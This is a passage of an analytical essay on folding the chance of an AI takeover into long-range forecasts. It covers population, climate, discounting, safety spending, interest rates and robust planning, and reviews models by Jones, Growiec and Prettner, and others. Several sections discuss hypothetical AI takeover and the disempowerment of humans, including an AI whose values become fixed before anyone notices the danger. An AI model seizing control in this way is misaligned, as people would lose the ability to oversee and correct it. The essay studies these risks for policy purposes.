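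Thorstad raised two objections to an earlier draft. The draft treated consumption as the source of the danger, although the risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from new technology. It also assumed that society would choose the best policy, although each country would prefer others to pay for safety that benefits everyone. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, which answers much of the first objection. The second still applies. AI companies face the same problem, since a company that slows down for safety bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit.

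The curve also depends on people staying in charge. Growiec and Prettner point out that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is dangerous, perhaps nobody will take the necessary precautions. This argument for falling risk therefore applies only to scenarios in which AI does not take over.

Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting one system in charge of preventing catastrophes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly suggests that total existential risk would probably stop rising soon after the first superintelligence appeared, because either a catastrophe would already have happened or the AI could prevent any others.

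That leaves out a plausible third case, in which several companies and governments each have a powerful AI and none can stop the others from building new ones. Every new system would then be another dangerous step, and the time of perils would last as long as the competition did. Forecasters who treat AI as a one-off risk assume that something ends this competition, and they should say what it is.

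### Why the baseline has to change too

The calculations so far have left the worlds without a takeover as Rennert and colleagues projected them. But if a takeover has a 10 per cent chance of happening, very capable AI must have at least a 10 per cent chance of existing, and it would also transform many worlds where people stay in charge. Humans might remain in control because AI progress stalled, because governments restrained it, or because the systems shared human goals. The baseline is therefore a mixture as well:

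forecast without takeover = *a* × stalled + *b* × restrained + *c* × shared goals

where *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone builds transformative AI before 2300, and a fifth of the worlds with such AI end in a takeover. The overall chance of a takeover is then 10 per cent. If transformative AI turned out to be certain, that chance would rise to 20 per cent. The share of worlds where people controlled the AI, or lived with AI that shared their goals, would rise from 40 to 80 per cent. The share of worlds without it, which the existing projection describes best, would fall from 50 per cent to zero. A forecaster who changed only the chance of a takeover would miss the larger changes in the other two shares.

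Economic growth in the worlds without a takeover could vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios from earlier studies. In the most modest, AI adds a total of 1.25 per cent to output over ten years. In another, world growth climbs from about 2 to 18 per cent a year by 2045 and stays there, so output doubles roughly every four years. In the fastest, growth reaches 30 per cent a year. None of these scenarios requires a hostile AI, so fast growth would make average output unusable even if the chance of a takeover were zero.

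**Worlds where AI stalls.** In these worlds, human thinking remains the scarce input to production, as in the "AI as a tool" scenario in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Growth, lifespans and warming could all resemble the existing projection, in which emissions roughly halve by 2100 and median warming is nearly 2.6°C above the pre-industrial level. Even this future is uncertain, because nobody knows when, or whether, fertility will begin to rise back towards the level that keeps a population steady. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) finds that the long-run size of the population depends on when that rise begins.

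**Worlds where people restrain AI.** Growth might be faster than in the stalled worlds, since people could use AI for medicine and engineering while banning more dangerous systems. Cleaner energy might also reduce warming. But the restraint would have to last. If it had a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking down each year from 2050, it would have only a 29 per cent chance of surviving until 2300. Many worlds classed as restrained in 2050 would therefore belong to another group by 2300.

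**Worlds where AI shares human goals.** Lifespans could change the population more than birth rates do. Suppose that AI medicine ended ageing in 2100, when ten billion people were alive, and that hardly anyone died afterwards. If 100 million babies were born each year, fewer than today, there would be about 30 billion people in 2300, well above the existing projection's 95th percentile of 20.5 billion.

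The climate in these worlds could get worse before it improved. Several specialists whom Rennert and colleagues asked about emissions expected high economic growth to increase emissions until at least 2050. They thought rapid and complete decarbonisation would most likely follow, with a small chance that emissions would keep rising substantially. They were not considering growth of 18 per cent a year, which would shorten this sequence and eventually make waste heat a problem too. An AI that shared human goals would have a reason to stop this growth before that happened or to move industry into space.

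*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes an economy that does not fit neatly into any of these groups. In it, AI respects human property, and both humans and AIs accumulate capital. People might prosper for centuries, or they might gradually lose control as their share of capital shrank. A forecaster has to decide which condition counts as a takeover before assigning probabilities. Otherwise, two forecasters who expect exactly the same events could report different values of *p*.

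### Interaction with other catastrophes

Pandemics, wars and asteroids can disrupt the projected course of events before AI does. Medical statisticians face a similar problem with competing risks, because a patient who dies in a car crash cannot later die of cancer. Adding up separate estimates for each cause would count some deaths twice.

Suppose that the hazard of an AI takeover is 0.2 per cent a year and that the hazard of some other catastrophe that ends civilisation is 0.1 per cent a year. Considered alone, they have a 42 and a 24 per cent chance of happening within 275 years, which add up to 66 per cent. If each event prevents the other, the chance that AI takes over first is

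0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) × (1 − 0.997^275) = 37 per cent

The chance that the other catastrophe comes first is 19 per cent, so the total is 56 per cent. The correction hardly matters when risks are small, but even modest yearly hazards accumulate into a large risk over three centuries.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It treats extinction and transformative AI as alternative ways the present period could end. The sign of transformative AI is a year of economic growth above 15 per cent. For the specialists, it adds a 5.1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 to a 25 per cent chance of transformative AI, for a total of 30.1 per cent. For the superforecasters, the total is 3.65 per cent.

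Adding the two probabilities is correct only if the two events cannot both happen, and the paper does assume that extinction is impossible once transformative AI exists. That assumption may be acceptable in a study of the value of scientific research, but it would be a serious mistake in a projection that includes takeovers. Such a projection has to include extinction a century after a period of explosive growth as one of its main possibilities.

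Catastrophes can also make each other more or less likely. A war between major powers might lead governments to give AI control of their armies, or it might destroy the factories that make advanced chips. Futurists study such connections with cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s. Experts first estimate the probability of each event, then how much that probability would change if each of the other events happened. A computer runs through the events many times in random order, adjusting the probabilities after each one, and counts how often each event occurs.

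The estimates have to be consistent. Suppose that the chance of a major war is 20 per cent, the overall chance of a takeover is 10 per cent, and a war would raise the chance of a takeover to 15 per cent. Then the chance of a takeover without a war has to be 8.75 per cent, because

0.20 × 15 + 0.80 × 8.75 = 10

The chance of both events is 3 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if they were unrelated. Two separate forecasts would not show that difference. Cross-impact analysis cannot improve the experts' guesses, and the number of guesses grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events need 90 estimates of how one affects another. The method is most useful for a short list of strongly connected events.

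The strongest connection may be between AI and everything else in the projection. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that safe and powerful AI could automate measures that prevent other catastrophes, such as detecting a new disease early or helping design a vaccine. Other risks would then be lower in worlds with well-behaved AI than in worlds where AI stalled, so a single estimate of pandemic risk cannot be right for both.

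Delaying AI can therefore reduce the risk from AI but prolong exposure to other dangers. Suppose that AI would bring a one-off 10 per cent risk if it arrived now, that other dangers pose a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and that safe AI would remove them. Waiting 50 years would expose people to about a 5 per cent risk from those other dangers, so the delay would improve the chance of survival only if it reduced the risk from AI to below 5.4 per cent. If safe AI would not remove the other dangers, people would face them in any case, and any reduction in the risk from AI would improve the chance of survival.

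In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the related point that stopping technological development is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. After such a stop, most of the remaining danger would come from people. The paper cites an estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, or less than 1 in 3,000 over the period to 2300. The risk from asteroids and volcanoes can therefore be the same in every branch without affecting the results much.

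### Publishing the branches separately

A combined forecast is useful for someone who needs one probability, such as the chance that fewer than a billion people will be alive in 2300. For most other purposes, forecasters should publish each branch separately, with its probability. An engineer planning a sea wall needs to know how many people it would protect if people were still in charge, and can't get that number from a blend that includes some empty worlds and some with 30 billion people.

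Karger and colleagues, for example, reported forecasts for each pace of AI progress beside the general forecast, and also asked how likely each pace was. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 per cent. The median economist's growth rates would produce a US economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with $43.7 trillion in the general forecast. The economists' general forecasts were close together, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario varied much more. Anyone who saw only the general forecast would have thought the economists were more certain than they were.

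Separate branches also let readers check whether the forecasts are consistent. If the general forecast of 2.5 per cent growth and the rapid forecast of 3.5 per cent were averages, growth in the other scenarios would have to average about 2.3 per cent. The forecasts are medians, so the check is approximate, but a large mismatch would be a reason to ask whether respondents had included rapid progress in their general forecast.

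The same approach could work for takeovers. Rennert and colleagues asked their emissions specialists for separate answers under five paths of income per head. Demographers could similarly estimate population in a world where AI had ended ageing, or where it limited the number of births in a reserve. People who study AI would estimate how likely those worlds were, and weak estimates from them would not affect the demographers' figures.

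Publishing branches without probabilities would cause a different problem. The US government's working group on the cost of carbon once took five economic scenarios that had no probabilities and treated them as equally likely. If a projection listed "no takeover", "takeover with survivors" and "extinction" in the same way, some readers would give each a probability of one third. Others would use only the branch they liked best.

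The probabilities will be rough and people will disagree about them, so forecasters should make them easy to change. Gan's paper has a companion web page where readers can run its model. A population projection could have one too, with a control for the chance of a takeover. A reader who put that chance at 1 per cent and another who put it at 50 per cent could then use the same branches and see how much of their disagreement about 2300 came from that number.

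## Effects on discounting, spending and long-term plans

A government pays for a sea wall now, but people benefit from it for a century or more. To compare the cost with the benefits, economists discount future benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. One reason for doing so is that humanity might die out before the later benefits arrive.

### Discounting and the cost of carbon

The standard formula for the yearly discount rate is

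r = δ + h + ηg

δ is pure time preference, the extent to which people give a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. The hazard rate, *h*, is here the yearly chance of extinction. Consumption per head grows at rate *g*, and η measures aversion to inequality over time. The last term reflects the fact that future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

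The Stern Review's figure of 0.1 per cent a year is a value for *h*. Its economists thought it wrong to care less about people because they were born later, so they set δ at about zero. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent a year, their discount rate was 1.4 per cent, of which the chance of extinction was only a small part.

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Rennert and colleagues report that the US government's interim figure in 2021 was $51, using a constant discount rate of 3 per cent. Suppose this rate made no allowance for the risk of extinction. Adding 0.1 percentage points to allow for that risk would lower the figure to about $49 if the damage were the same every year until 2300, or to about $47 if it grew by 2 per cent a year.

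A one-off risk, by contrast, reduces the weight of all later damage by the same proportion. If the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent and a quarter of takeovers cause extinction, the cost of carbon falls by at most 2.5 per cent, or about $1.30.

The economic growth that advanced AI might bring could matter much more. Analysts often assume that climate damage rises in proportion to output. The damage then grows at rate *g* while the discount rate includes ηg, so the weight of future damage shrinks each year by

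δ + h + (η − 1)g

If η is 1, growth does not change the weight given to losing a particular share of output. If η is 1.5 and the economy booms, growing by 25 per cent a year, losing that share 30 years into the boom counts about 2 per cent as much as losing it today. If such a boom began soon in 40 per cent of possible futures, the average cost of carbon could fall by nearly 40 per cent, even if people controlled the AI in all of those futures.

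Growiec and Prettner point out that analysts can add a constant risk of extinction to the discount rate only if the decision being studied does not change that risk. Building a sea wall meets this condition because it does not affect the chance of an AI takeover. Decisions to build more powerful AI or fund safety research do affect that chance, so they need models in which the risk can change.

### When people survive

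Extinction fits the formula because it leaves nobody to benefit. After disempowerment there are still people whom today's decisions can help or harm. An analyst could therefore give each branch its own weight. Compared with a world where no takeover was possible, a future benefit would count for

(1 − p) + p × s × b × m

Here *p* is the chance of a takeover, *s* is the share of people who survive it, and *b* is the share of the benefit that still reaches them. The last factor, *m*, is the value of an extra dollar to a survivor, relative to its value to the same person without a takeover.

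Suppose *p* is 10 per cent, half of humanity survives, and survivors have a tenth of the income they would otherwise have had. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to them. A benefit that reached all of them would count for 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × 10, or 1.4, compared with 1 if no takeover were possible. But if the AI had moved everyone away from the coast, a sea wall would count for only 0.9, the same as if every takeover caused extinction.

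Growiec and Prettner define "doom" as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and they give both a value of zero in their calculations. This values a comfortable life under AI rule the same as death. People who care deeply about self-government may think such a life much worse than a free one, but few would call it worthless.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He asks how long people should keep using it. They gain from another year of use as long as

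g / h > v

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and consumption per head was about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. The ratio on the left is 10. People should therefore use the AI until they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. In these models it is the same number as η. If the coefficient is 1, *v* rises slowly, and people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, the ratio falls to 5, and people should never start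 using it.

The difference arises because a coefficient above 1 limits how well off anyone can be. Someone near that limit gains little from being richer but would still lose a great deal by dying.

In a second model, the danger comes only once, when people first use the AI. The table gives the largest risk of extinction that Jones finds worth taking.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
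|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a much larger one because an extra year of life is as valuable to a rich person as any other year. When Jones lowers the discount rate to give the future more weight, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent in the case where consumption is infinite and the death rate is halved.

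That result depends on treating a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person's risk is the same, but only extinction prevents later generations from being born and ends everything people have built together. Jones acknowledges that many people would not treat the two alike, which could justify more caution. He also leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. A forum essay, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the options of pausing and of growing without advanced AI, and finds that they weaken the case for taking large risks.

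Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about a benevolent planner choosing between ordinary growth without a takeover and growth of 30 per cent a year under AI. The first three columns below give their results for a discount rate of 3 per cent. The last column gives the results of repeating their calculation with Jones's value for a year of life.

| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable one-off risk | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | One-off risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
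|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, which fits most estimates for individuals better than a value of 1 or less. They conclude that the planner should reject AI unless it is almost completely safe. They also consider a risk that keeps rising as people consume more, which the planner would never accept with this coefficient.

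Their limit of 0.28 per cent is less secure than it looks because it depends heavily on the value they give to life. Their figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With a coefficient of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for Jones's average American. With Jones's value of life, the limit rises to 16 per cent. The ceiling on well-being still makes a large difference in the last column, but the effect of the value of life is easier to overlook.

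The people who decide may also be much less cautious than this planner. Growiec and Prettner expect a few company heads and politicians to decide, under pressure from competitors and perhaps with an unusually high tolerance for risk.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If people are going to develop AI anyway, the practical question is how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins by comparing the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3 per cent of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

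US agencies value an American life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. How much of this a government should actually spend depends on how far the money reduces the risk. If *s* is the share of GDP spent on safety, the best level satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

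Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value. With a risk of 1 per cent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the government should spend nearly 2 per cent of GDP.

His full model gives a higher figure. It assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the end of ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only people already alive, and including one future generation of the same size raises the spending to 29.5 per cent.

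Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third, it was zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. For example, if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent and nothing else changes, the government should spend nothing.

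The weakest assumption is about effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has presumably risen since, but there may not be enough capable researchers or good projects to use thousands of times as much. Jones's calculation is good evidence that more spending is worthwhile but weak evidence for any particular amount, and he told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

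Growiec and Prettner give even larger figures. With a coefficient of 1, their planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. The figure is so high because they assume that the economy would be growing by 30 per cent a year, so consuming an eighth as much would mean being only about seven years behind. It measures what safety would be worth to a society that was rapidly becoming very rich, so it can't serve as a budget for a present-day government.

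### Interest rates as evidence

The discounting formula also predicts interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die before they can spend their savings, so borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, conclude that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. Share prices are a worse guide to investors' expectations, because rapid growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

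Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so they provide less independent evidence than the number of data points suggests, but other tests, including one based on news about patents, gave similar results. No data can test the link with extinction in the same way.

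In an earlier forum essay, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

Low rates are better evidence against a widespread belief that AI will soon transform the world than against a wild card. If investors saw a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years, the formula would add only

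−ln(0.9) / 30 = 0.35 per cent a year

to the interest rate on a 30-year loan. A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth would add about the same. Real rates on 30-year US government bonds rose from below zero in 2021 to more than 2 per cent in 2025, but central banks also raised their rates in that period and governments borrowed heavily. An effect of a third of a percentage point would be hard to find among these causes.

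Others question whether the effect would appear at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brought entirely new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more to afford them. Someone who feared extinction might also keep saving, since money would still be useful if the world survived.

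Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, describes how expectations about AI would push interest rates up. If households' wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control, they will compete to build up wealth beforehand. In his model, this competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without it. Rates that high would be easy to notice, so ordinary rates suggest that few investors expect this competition to begin soon, but they are only weak evidence that those investors are right.

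### Plans that suit several futures

Planners face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the probabilities of the futures that matter to them. They can then look for a plan that works reasonably well in most of those futures and that they can change later, rather than the plan with the best average result.

| Plan | Ordinary growth, people in charge | Very fast growth, people in charge | Takeover with survivors |
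|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | Useful | May soon be obsolete | Useful if people may stay on the coast |
| Pensions paid from taxes on wages | Work if there are enough workers | Fail if wages collapse, unless the state finds another tax | Depend on the AI |
| Pensions paid from investments | Work | Could pay very well | Work only if the AI respects property |
| Cuts in carbon emissions | Useful | Useful until cheaper methods replace them | Useful if people live outdoors and industry does not overheat the planet |
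| Archives | Useful | Useful | Could be very valuable |

Extinction would make all of these worthless to people, so it does not help a planner choose between them.

Most of the value of an ordinary infrastructure project comes early. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the first 50 years account for 77 per cent of the value of a benefit that lasts for ever. A bridge that is worth building for its first few decades is still worth building when an AI takeover is possible. Very durable projects are more exposed to this risk, but planners can often divide them into stages.

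Suppose a city can either build a high sea wall now for $100 million, or build a low one for $80 million and raise it in 2060 for another $80 million. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the later payment is worth about $29 million today, so the low wall is the better choice if the chance of having to raise it is below about 68 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of AI takeover would rarely change this decision by itself, but it might change if there were a large chance that AI will transform construction or where people live.

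**Pensions.** A pension scheme funded by taxes on wages could run out of money if AI did nearly all the work, even in a very rich economy. Investments would spread the risk, and a government could prepare by taxing capital as well as wages. If AI medicine greatly lengthened lives, schemes that promised a fixed income from the age of 65 until death would fail, so linking the retirement age to life expectancy would be safer.

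The possibility of a takeover is a poor reason for individuals to stop saving. A 10 per cent chance of losing everything over 35 years is equivalent to losing about 0.3 per cent of the fund each year, which is less than many pension funds charge in fees. People who stopped saving because they expected a takeover would be poor in old age if it never happened.

**Climate policy.** Cutting emissions over the next few decades is useful in several possible futures, and the cleaner air brings benefits almost immediately. Plans that leave most of the work to future AI do badly if AI progress stalls. Estimates of damage in 2250 are the least reliable part of climate policy, because they depend on people still farming, building and working in roughly familiar ways.

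**Archives.** Storing knowledge takes few resources and could help people in a reserve, or people rebuilding after an AI had stopped working. The best archives would be on durable materials, in many places, and readable without a computer. They should include practical instructions as well as literature and history. Nuclear waste storage should be similarly simple, because a sealed underground store that needs no guards is safer across these futures than one that relies on human inspectors for centuries.

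### Whether the risk outweighs everything else

If the future could contain a trillion people, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average. By this reasoning, preventing an AI catastrophe could take priority over hospitals, schools and all other public spending, even if each dollar reduced the risk only slightly.

In Jones's spending model, this argument quickly leads to extreme policies. The government should spend 29.5 per cent of GDP if the model includes one future generation, and about 83 per cent if it includes a thousand generations of the same size.

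Shulman and Thornley accept that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they reject justifying it by longtermism, the view that the far future should count heavily in decisions today. Longtermism would require enormous sacrifices from the present generation, and they argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on that. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which values the lives of people already here, is enough to support much higher spending. It also limits that spending, because money spent on AI safety has to save more present lives than it would in a hospital.

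Arguments from enormous stakes can also support opposite conclusions. In Jones's earlier model, giving more weight to the future made people accept a 91 per cent risk of extinction in return for longer lives. Because small changes in the assumptions can turn extreme caution into extreme recklessness, planners have good reason not to base their decisions on one such calculation alone.

The risk of an AI takeover could dominate only decisions that might change that risk, such as those about AI research, regulation and safety spending. It does not dominate most long-term plans, such as sea walls and pensions, because they cannot make a takeover more or less likely.
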